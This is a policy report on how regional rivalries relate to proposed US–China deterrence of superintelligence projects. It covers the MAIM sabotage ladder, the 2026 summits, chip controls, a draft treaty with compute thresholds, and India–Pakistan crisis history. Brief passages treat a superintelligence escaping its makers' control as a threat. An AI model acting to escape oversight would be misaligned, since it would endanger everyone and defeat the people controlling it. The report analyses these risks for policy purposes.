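# Regional Rivalries Beneath US–China AI Deterrence

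## Two levels of rivalry and four pairs of states

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each has reason to worry about what the other might do with a large lead. Some strategists therefore expect or recommend that the two countries restrain each other's most dangerous AI projects, by threat or by agreement. In this report, "great-power AI deterrence" means this mutual restraint. So far it is mostly a forecast and a proposal, and it is unclear what the US–China summits of 2026 will lead to.

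Four older regional rivalries lie beneath the one between the United States and China: India and Pakistan, India and China, Israel and Iran, and the two Koreas. These states were preparing to fight each other long before language models existed, and their armed forces now want AI too. If the United States and China restrained each other over AI, the other six states might follow, provided the restraint covered the kind of AI they care about or the great powers that arm them insisted. They could just as easily carry on as before. A regional crisis could even draw in both great powers and wreck whatever they had agreed.

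Armies already use AI to sort intelligence, propose targets and steer drones. Superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is still a goal for some companies. The best-known theory of AI deterrence between Washington and Beijing concerns superintelligence and is modeled on nuclear strategy.

### From nuclear deterrence to MAIM

To deter a rival is to make some action look too costly, or too unlikely to work, to be worth trying. Between nuclear powers the cost does most of the work. A state has a second-strike capability when enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. Where both sides have one, they are mutually vulnerable, and neither gains by shooting first. (The same condition may make smaller fights safer to start, a claim known as the stability–instability paradox.)

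The wish for a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason governments modernise their nuclear weapons, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Kristensen and Korda write that missiles with several independently aimed warheads threaten the ability to strike second, because one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. A government in a crisis may therefore feel pressure to launch its missiles before it loses them. India, Pakistan and North Korea are all working on missiles of this type.

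In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as an AI counterpart to this standoff. Under MAIM, a state does not bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

The argument starts from the fear that one country could gain a monopoly on superintelligence and use it to speed up all its later military research. That research might produce a cyberweapon able to destroy a rival's infrastructure, though the rival's nuclear weapons would still work. It might also produce a way to find submarines and mobile launchers, or an impenetrable missile defence, either of which would eliminate the rival's second-strike capability. A failed project would also endanger the rival, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would threaten everyone. From China's perspective, an American project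 therefore threatens its survival whether it succeeds or fails, and the United States has the same reason to fear a Chinese project.

What could a frightened rival do about it? Hendrycks and colleagues lay out a ladder:

- Espionage comes first: reading a developer's internal messages, breaking into staff phones, learning where the hardware is.
- Covert sabotage follows. Insiders tamper with training data or with the model's trained parameters, or hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished system disappoints.
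- Overt cyberattacks go after the cooling systems of data centres or the power plants that feed them.
- Physical strikes on data centres are a late resort, and one that the three think probably unnecessary.
- Beyond that lie broader hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat is meant to hold AI projects back because they are hard to protect. No current defence can stop a hypersonic missile from hitting an above-ground data centre. Building one underground takes three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a foreign intelligence service can still blackmail its employees. A government that understands this expects to lose its project before completion, so it has a reason to accept inspections and go slowly.

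*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that under MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, states threaten to act before a dangerous AI system exists rather than to retaliate after an attack. It compares this to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and the original MAIM paper likewise uses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment equipment, as its model of covert sabotage. These are awkward precedents for "mutual" deterrence because in both, stronger states disrupted a weaker one that could not do the same to them.

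A second difficulty is that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who make this point. The answer is that graduated sabotage still helps, because it pushes the racing state towards less risky methods, makes it spend money on protection and exposes its intentions. That is reasonable, but it is weaker than the original promise that nobody dares to race.

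*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the argument into three premises and gives each a rough probability. The first is that China expects a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all power (about 70%). The second is that China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (about 60%, given the first). The third is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%, given both). Multiplying these gives a probability of roughly 25% that all three hold. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they are useful for showing that the doubt is spread fairly evenly across the three premises.

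Delaney adds that the game-theoretic logic "applies to any pair of rival countries". Its form does, but for India and Pakistan the first premise would be that Pakistan believes India is close to a superintelligence and nobody else is. Without that belief, the other two premises don't apply.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is mostly about superpowers, but under its rule a project is in danger if *any* rival judges the risk unacceptable. Read literally, that makes every regional power a possible saboteur. The paper also calls for great powers to stop chip smuggling so that "rogue regimes" never acquire much compute (the specialised chips AI needs and the calculations done on them), since MAIM works only among rational actors. It mentions North Korea as a thief of cryptocurrency whose methods an escaped AI might copy. Some regional states would thus take part in the standoff, while the participants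 would keep others from acquiring much compute, but the paper does not specify which states belong in each group.

### The trouble with watching a rival

All of this assumes that rivals can tell how far along a project is. Jason Ross Arnold disputed this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Rivals can use spies and satellites to count chips and data centres, he argued, but progress may come from a better algorithm, which is much harder to observe. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 whose quality and low cost surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come too fast for anyone to react, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can itself provoke a crisis, because an agent who monitors a rival's research is well placed to steal it.

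Bad information can lead to two kinds of error. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to build superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a new model design and respond too late. If each side knows that the other may attack because of bad information, each has a motive to strike early.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but deny that it counts against MAIM. They reply that any race to superintelligence would involve poor visibility, and that MAIM at least proposes to remedy it with inspections, agreed steps of escalation, and continuing talks about what each side will not tolerate. They would draw one line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design the next generation of AI systems. They expect getting from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for a rival to act. They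 think other limits can stay vague, just as the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response.

The reply works as a defence of the proposals, but less well as a defence of the claim that MAIM already describes the world. To carry out a threat to sabotage a project at the right moment, someone has to recognise that moment, and uncertainty makes this hard whether it comes from MAIM or from the race itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still describe AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. They also find it hard to imagine either great power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they allow that clear signs of runaway AI progress could change minds.

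Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that if better protection made projects resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. They regard that situation as dangerously unstable.

Scholars also disagree about whether the underlying fear is justified. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will not enable a disarming first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack in real conditions, and the defender has decoys, random movement and systems cut off from any network. In the same volume, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still attack. Fearon's argument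 also depends on the defender being well prepared, and a state with a few dozen warheads, or with no working missile submarines, could find it harder to believe.

### Three things called a race

Writers on AI use "race" loosely. Kreps and colleagues did not define the term for the contributors to their edited volume, and they cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone. For regional states, three meanings need to be distinguished.

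MAIM addresses only the race for **frontier models**, the contest to train the most capable general-purpose systems. This race takes enormous amounts of compute, and on the more dramatic theories, the winner could dominate everyone else.

**Military applications** of AI include drones that find their way when the enemy jams their signals, air defences that react faster, and decision-support systems, which sort intelligence and propose targets or actions to a human commander. An army can buy these or adapt a model that someone else trained. Rivals can compete hard over them for decades without either coming close to superintelligence.

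Countries also compete for **national prestige and industry**. They want home-grown AI companies, domestic data centres, models that work well in national languages, and a seat at international summits. Governments call this a race as well, but several countries can benefit at once, and coming fourth does not threaten a country's survival.

A headline about India "racing" China could refer to any of these, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. The distinction also matters because great-power restraint may not limit every kind of rivalry. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter bids for superintelligence, but they also urge states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, carefully integrate AI into command and control, and build AI chips at home. Even if MAIM worked exactly as designed, the Indian, Israeli and South Korean armies could go on buying military AI as fast as they liked.

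The two levels of rivalry are connected in one way. Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence race to speed up the automation of warfare as a whole, and they suggest that automated nuclear launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. This is still a worry about the future. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems mainly does support work such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring.

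### Four dyads

Strategists call a pair of rival states a dyad. In the table below, a patron is a great power that supplies arms, technology or protection.

| Dyad | Nuclear status (warheads, January 2026) | Main patron | Last armed clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | Both declared: India about 190, Pakistan about 170 | India: none in the strict sense; arms from Russia, France, the United States and others. Pakistan: China | Four-day conflict, May 2025; small-arms fire, July 2026 |
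| India–China | Both declared: India about 190, China about 620 | India: as above. China: none, being a great power itself | Galwan valley, June 2020 (last deaths); brawl near Tawang, December 2022 |
| Israel–Iran | Israel about 90, undeclared; Iran none | Israel: United States. Iran: none with a duty to defend it; ties to Russia and China | War of 2026, with the United States on Israel's side |
| North Korea–South Korea | North about 60; South none, under an American guarantee | North: China and Russia. South: United States | Southern warning shots, August 2026; last deadly exchange of fire, November 2010 |

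The warhead figures are estimates by Kristensen and Korda, and the Israeli one is especially uncertain because Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. The column of clashes includes events of very different scale. SIPRI (2026) counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three in 2024, and two of the six were India–Pakistan and Iran against Israel and the United States. The shooting in July 2026 was much smaller. According to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir*, Indian troops fired at suspicious movement on the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir, and the other side fired back.

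Of the four pairs, only India–Pakistan and India–China consist of two declared nuclear powers, so mutual vulnerability applies in something like its textbook form only to them. They differ in that China has more than three times as many warheads as India and would be a party to any great-power AI deterrence as well as a regional rival. Any limit Beijing accepted for Washington's sake would change what India faces, even if India had agreed to nothing. Pakistan in turn arms against India, so the two pairs are linked in what analysts call a strategic chain.

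Israel and Iran have no nuclear balance. Rendall and colleagues raise doubts about attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, but those doubts protect only Israel. Israel and the United States have already bombed Iran's nuclear sites. It is unclear whether the war of 2026 is over. The American and Iranian presidents signed an interim deal to end it in June, but *US-Iran peace talks postponed, clouding prospects for lasting truce* (Bose, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026) reported that the follow-up talks had been postponed. By August Iran was insisting that the deal had never taken effect, according to *Iran denies extending ceasefire with US, says agreement never entered implementation phase* (Reuters, 2026). *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) described renewed negotiations between the two governments in November.

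On the Korean peninsula, only North Korea has nuclear weapons. South Korea relies on the United States to answer a nuclear attack on its behalf, so its deterrence depends on a decision made in Washington. The border is tense, though short of war. Yonhap's *N. Korean troops cross MDL more than 20 times in August* (2026) reports that North Korean soldiers crossed it more than 20 times in August 2026, compared with 17 times in all of 2025. AsiaOne's *South Korea says it fired warning shots after North Korean soldiers crossed* (2026) describes one incident in which South Korean troops fired warning shots and the North Korean soldiers turned back.

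## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and where it leaves other states

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and talked about AI at each meeting. They agreed to hold a dialogue, to open a channel for AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. These agreements do not limit the training of frontier models, so they fall short of great-power AI deterrence, and no other state is a party to them.

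### Three summits and an incident channel

After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Both sides also began to describe their whole relationship as one of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the American and Chinese summaries and found that the two governments meant different things by the phrase, with Washington using it to promote deals and Beijing using it to promote a doctrine.

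Talks on AI then advanced mostly through trade negotiators. They discussed it during economic consultations just before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats.

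The visit ended with two nearly identical announcements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but the White House called the subject "super intelligence", while China's State Council called it AI. Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence", so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about the superintelligence that MAIM addresses. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House listed the new name among the things the two sides had agreed on.

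Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. An American AI agent breaking into a Chinese bank might count, or a naval drone firing without orders. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough, but they valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

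The September announcements on AI create a forum and a line of communication. They do not limit any project, require either government to report anything specific, or give either a way to check on the other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed that the next round of the dialogue was due in November, but the Chinese accounts of that month's presidential meeting do not mention one.

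Two of the regional states came up in Washington, but as nuclear problems. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon and that they discussed North Korea. The AI channel connects only the United States and China. If an Israeli targeting program or an Indian drone caused an incident, Washington and Beijing could call each other, but the two states in danger of fighting would need another way to talk.

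### Humans in military decisions

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November dealt with military AI more directly, at least according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke about it on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the commitment in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

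The first promise would cover a single drone's choice of a single target, but an army could keep the last by having a general order the offensive, even if software then picked every target.

The Chinese accounts do not mention the military. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, much as he had in September. The longer Chinese-language report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds only that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Official summaries omit a great deal, and Xi's general call for human control is compatible with what Bessent described. Still, the specific military commitment rests on the word of Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and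 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

Bessent said that competition to build better models would not affect the understanding, and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The idea might still spread to regional rivals. Several governments have already given assurances that humans will control nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such assurances. The Shenzhen understanding does not bind India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, and it has no agreed text that they could sign.

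The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says that Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). India and South Korea are members of the G20, but Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea are not. Given the preparations, I would not expect the summit to do much for outsiders. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the common agenda. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume prepared for the meeting, lists super intelligence as something to support.

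### American chip rules that reach other countries

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new measures extend to overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A ban on shipping hardware to China does not stop Chinese developers from training models on chips they rent abroad. The best chip that China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it is trying to build its own.

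Unlike the summits, these rules impose duties outside the United States and China. A company in the Gulf or South-East Asia that wants American chips has to check who its customers are, whatever its own government thinks of the US–China rivalry. The threat behind the rules is credible because the supplier can withhold chips. But the rules are aimed at Chinese users, not at host countries that want to train their own models.

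China has been courting the same countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 states, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). So for now both powers largely compete for third states as markets and partners, whereas an agreement to restrain superintelligence would require them to police those states together.

### A treaty drafted for two powers

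The most detailed plan for doing so is a draft treaty from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction. Their plan would allow existing AI to stay in use, presumably including most of today's military software.

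The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, and sets two thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the coalition bans training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and submits to monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely.

The ban is strict enough that training DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP) would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they expect negotiators to adjust it.

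To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence services and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

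If each chip manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the 16 chips allowed under the limit would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow to be much of a threat. However, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so a small group could cross the lower threshold unnoticed.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Other states would join an agreement run by those two governments. The council could later admit states with significant power or special leverage over AI development, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over amendments so that the rules can change quickly.

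To persuade other states to join, the draft offers them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. If a state still pursued superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt its project. This resembles MAIM, except that the two leading powers would sabotage outsiders rather than each other.

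Scher and colleagues insist on worldwide enforcement because they expect developers not bound by a pause to catch up. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would do so in around six months if the United States paused alone. If the United States and China both paused but no one else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues admit that governments currently lack the political will for a worldwide pause, that the United States would lose its lead, and that inspectors might learn secrets.

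### How the option could be lost

Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft, has since examined how long such a treaty will remain possible. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how easily they could be undone. A government that refuses inspection can later allow it, but chips that have spread to hidden sites are hard to recover, and knowledge of a better algorithm cannot be erased.

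Several of these dangers grow with the number of states involved. Smuggled chips leave no sales records. Governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips, and may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Researchers may move to countries that do not cooperate. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or threats of force could deal with a few holdouts, but that enough untracked hardware in such states would make the system unworkable.

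Even honest states face the problem of convincing their rivals that they are hiding nothing. Barnett's argument is mainly about the major powers, but it has some force for regional rivals too. Pakistan would want proof that Indian military sites held no secret computing cluster, and India would be unlikely to accept China's assurances about Pakistan.

Better algorithms make this more urgent. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years at the slow rate, or in just over one year at the fast rate. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in two weeks. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, although research is much harder to inspect.

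A trained model is even harder to contain. Anyone with access can copy it, other governments could never be sure that every copy had been deleted, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. A treaty focused on large training runs would therefore not stop a regional state from using a dangerous model that had leaked to it.

### Would other states follow?

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition of the United States and China could attract nearly every other state, because the two powers are influential and because other governments are likely to come to understand the danger. The second reason may be right, but the first looks doubtful for several of the regional rivals.

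The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers and asked all other states to accept inspections in exchange for civilian technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India has long objected to the treaty's division between recognised nuclear powers and everyone else. An Executive Council of two would repeat that division, with China among the privileged states and India excluded.

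India also has no patron that could get it to sign, since it belongs to neither the American nor the Chinese camp. It would have to allow inspections under a system in which China held one of the two leading seats. An early place on the council might persuade India to sign, but it would give Pakistan grounds to object.

Iran and North Korea pose a different problem. Both have resisted nuclear inspectors. North Korea expelled them in 2009, and Iran restricted their access after the 2025 attacks on its nuclear sites. Both are already under heavy sanctions, so the threat of more has less effect. That would leave disruption, which is risky to attempt against a nuclear-armed North Korea.

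Other governments' consent may not matter much. Barnett notes that a handful of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that only a few suppliers make the specialised memory and lithography machines the factories need. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. New chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. A state that cannot buy the chips therefore cannot make them or train a frontier model, even if it has not signed an agreement.

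*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same concentration when it models a superintelligence moratorium as a game between just two states. Each state chooses to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. If both governments consider the catastrophe bad enough, pausing serves each one's self-interest better than racing. If they fear it somewhat less, they pause only if they trust each other. In another outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing, hoping to overtake.

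That last outcome is uncomfortably close to the position of a third state under a US–China pause. Roussel and colleagues take the gap between the leader and the laggard as given, but a pause by the leaders would let other states narrow it. Leaving those states out is therefore safest while the race continues and becomes less safe once the pause begins. Control of the chip supply could slow them, but it would have to last as long as the pause.

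Whether it would hold depends a good deal on China. The critical factories and machines are mostly in places that cooperate with Washington, such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and the United States currently uses that advantage against China. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times say that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the November rules are helping to create a second source of advanced chips. A joint agreement could still work, because Beijing could control its own exporters. Without one, Pakistan or Iran could buy the chips from China instead.

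There is a fairly strong case that the United States and China could control frontier AI training on their own, provided they act together and before many more chips have spread. The case is much weaker for military AI, because much of it can run on existing models and on hardware that armies already own.

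## Nuclear weapons and small wars: India and Pakistan from 1999 to 2019

A deal that restrained frontier AI but not drones and targeting software would put the United States and China in a position familiar to nuclear powers, in which fear prevents the worst outcome but leaves plenty of room for smaller conflicts. India and Pakistan have been in this position since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, lists the Kargil conflict of 1999 and then military crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. Most scholars explain this record with the stability–instability paradox. AI played no significant part in the crises up to 2019, so they are a fair test of the nuclear argument before anyone extends it to AI.

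### Where the paradox comes from

In 1954 the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart suggested that the hydrogen bomb, by making full-scale war less likely, made limited wars more likely. Glenn Snyder gave the standard version in a 1965 essay: the more stable the nuclear balance, the less stable the balance at lower levels of violence. The nuclear balance is stable when both sides have a second-strike capability. Robert Jervis generalised the point in 1984, writing that a military balance that is stable at the level of all-out nuclear war "will become less stable at lower levels of violence". Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes both Snyder and Jervis, and notes that Snyder was reporting a point others often made. Snyder also added that "one could argue precisely the opposite", a qualification that later writers mostly left out.

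The original case was Western Europe in the 1950s. The United States had promised to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons, but the promise became hard to believe once the Soviet Union could devastate American cities in return. A president might start a nuclear war over an attack on the United States, but probably not over one on France. NATO also expected to lose a war fought without nuclear weapons. Washington responded by deliberately making escalation more likely. It stationed troops where any invasion would involve them at once, and it put short-range nuclear weapons where commanders would have to use them or lose them.

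Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, draws two conditions from this history: escalation has to be unlikely, and the state that wants to change the borders has to be stronger in a conventional war. South Asia doesn't meet the second condition, because Pakistan wants to change the border in Kashmir and is the weaker side. In the early 2000s India had about 1.17 million active-duty soldiers to Pakistan's 550,000, and twice as many combat aircraft. Pakistan could match India for a few weeks, since much of the Indian army is normally based far from the border, but India could expect to win outright over several months.

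If nuclear war were impossible, Pakistan would have good reason not to raid India, because India could respond with an invasion. Kapur argues that Pakistan could attack because escalation was possible. A small attack was unlikely to start a nuclear war immediately, but an Indian invasion in response might, so Indian leaders would hesitate to invade. The danger also drew the attention of foreign governments, which Pakistan hoped would press India to negotiate over Kashmir.

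On the standard view, measures that make nuclear war less likely could lead to more small wars. On Kapur's view, they would weaken the protection Pakistan gets from the risk of nuclear war, so Pakistan would probably attack less often.

### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999 soldiers from Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry, supported by civilian insurgents, crossed the Line of Control near Kargil. They took a strip of mountain 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, from which they could threaten the supply routes of Indian forces in Kashmir. Pakistan claimed that the intruders were independent militants. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting, enough to meet the usual scholarly definition of a war.

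In 2004 Jalil Jilani, who then handled South Asia at Pakistan's foreign ministry, told Kapur that nuclear weapons had made Pakistan feel much less threatened, and that there were limits to what India could do in response. He said India had been deterred by knowing that a conventional fight could always "get out of hand". His account is close to Kapur's theory and he was in a position to know, although he gave it five years after the event. Pakistan's leaders also thought, correctly, that the terrain favoured them, but they were badly wrong to think that other countries would take their side.

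India fought only on its own side of the Line of Control, even though that meant sending infantry uphill under machine-gun fire at more than 15,000 feet. In 1965 it had responded to an attack in Kashmir by widening the war, but this time the government ruled that out. Instead, India raised its strength in the sector from fewer than 10 battalions to more than 50 and went on the offensive. Pakistan, which had lost hundreds of soldiers and had no diplomatic support, withdrew in July under an arrangement the United States brokered.

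Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, finds nuclear deterrence the most convincing explanation for why India did not cross the Line of Control during the 1999 Kargil war, and Kapur thinks it was at least part of the explanation. The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, compare two well-known accounts. In a later article, Kapur quoted V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, as explaining that India stayed on its side mainly to win international support. Šumit Ganguly dismissed world opinion as a motive and inferred that Pakistan's bomb must have been the reason. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter.

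They also object to Kapur's use of testimony from Benazir Bhutto, a former Pakistani prime minister. They argue that she described a deterrent against Indian attack, that believing in a deterrent is different from being emboldened by it, and that she was out of office in 1999. The point about her being out of office is fair. The distinction between deterrence and boldness is a weaker objection, because Bhutto tentatively connected the two in an interview for the 2005 article. She said that Pakistan's ability to ward off an Indian attack "may have led to the conclusion" that a small uprising in Kashmir could bring the dispute back to the world's attention.

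War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* goes further and denies that nuclear weapons explain Pakistan's boldness at all. It also gives a reason scholars argue so hard over Kargil. By its count, the forces of two nuclear-armed states had fought each other only one other time, in the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969.

### The standoff of 2001–02

Kargil persuaded many Indian officials that they had been too cautious. Malik reasoned that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, "India could do something similar". George Fernandes, India's defence minister at the time, argued that Pakistan would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first, because India might lose part of its population in a nuclear exchange but Pakistan might disappear.

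In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian Parliament. India blamed two Pakistan-based groups, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed, and moved about 500,000 troops to the border, the largest mobilisation in its history. It demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 suspects, close militant training camps and stop fighters from crossing into Indian Kashmir. Fernandes told Kapur that any further attack would have meant a conventional war.

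In another attack, on 14 May 2002, militants killed 32 people at an Indian army camp at Kaluchak, most of them relatives of soldiers. India still did not invade, and in October it began to withdraw. Kapur writes that India held back because it had lost the element of surprise, because an invasion would have angered the United States while Washington needed Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan, and because a large war would have caused heavy losses and might have turned nuclear. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered.

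India kept half a million troops in the field for ten months and gained something, though perhaps not much for an effort of that size. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned the two groups in January 2002, but Pakistan never handed over the suspects. For a while fewer fighters crossed the line, and by the Indian government's count, militant incidents in Indian Kashmir fell from 4,522 in 2001 to 4,038 in 2002.

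### Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot. It was India's first air attack on undisputed Pakistani territory since the 1971 war. India described the strike as "non-military", meaning that it had targeted militants and not Pakistan's armed forces.

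Pakistani aircraft struck back the next day, dropping bombs near Indian army positions. They then shot down an Indian fighter, and its pilot landed on the Pakistani side. In the confusion, Indian air defences shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing the six airmen on board. Imran Khan, Pakistan's prime minister, asked on television whether either country could risk a miscalculation given the weapons both had. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and the crisis faded.

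Both governments seem to have believed they could keep the exchange small, and each chose targets that made it easier for the other to stop. That April, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told election crowds that his country no longer feared Pakistan's nuclear threats. Luck also helped limit the fighting. Villagers beat the captured pilot before Pakistani soldiers took him away, and if he had died, the Indian government would have faced heavy pressure to strike again.

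Balakot fits the standard paradox better than Kargil does. The stronger state used limited force, apparently because it thought a nuclear reply unlikely. Kapur had already argued in 2005 that growing confidence in the nuclear balance was making India bolder. On his account, the paradox holds for India but is reversed for Pakistan. Pakistan has relied on India's fear of escalation, while India has come to rely on escalation being unlikely. If each acts on its own belief in the same crisis, Pakistan may expect India to stop at a point where India sees no reason to.

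### What the statistics show

Case studies of India and Pakistan cannot show how the two would have behaved without nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) tries to get around this by comparing pairs of states across the whole international system and separating wars from lesser disputes. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war dropped sharply while risk-taking in minor disputes went up, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. When only one had them, both disputes and wars became more likely.

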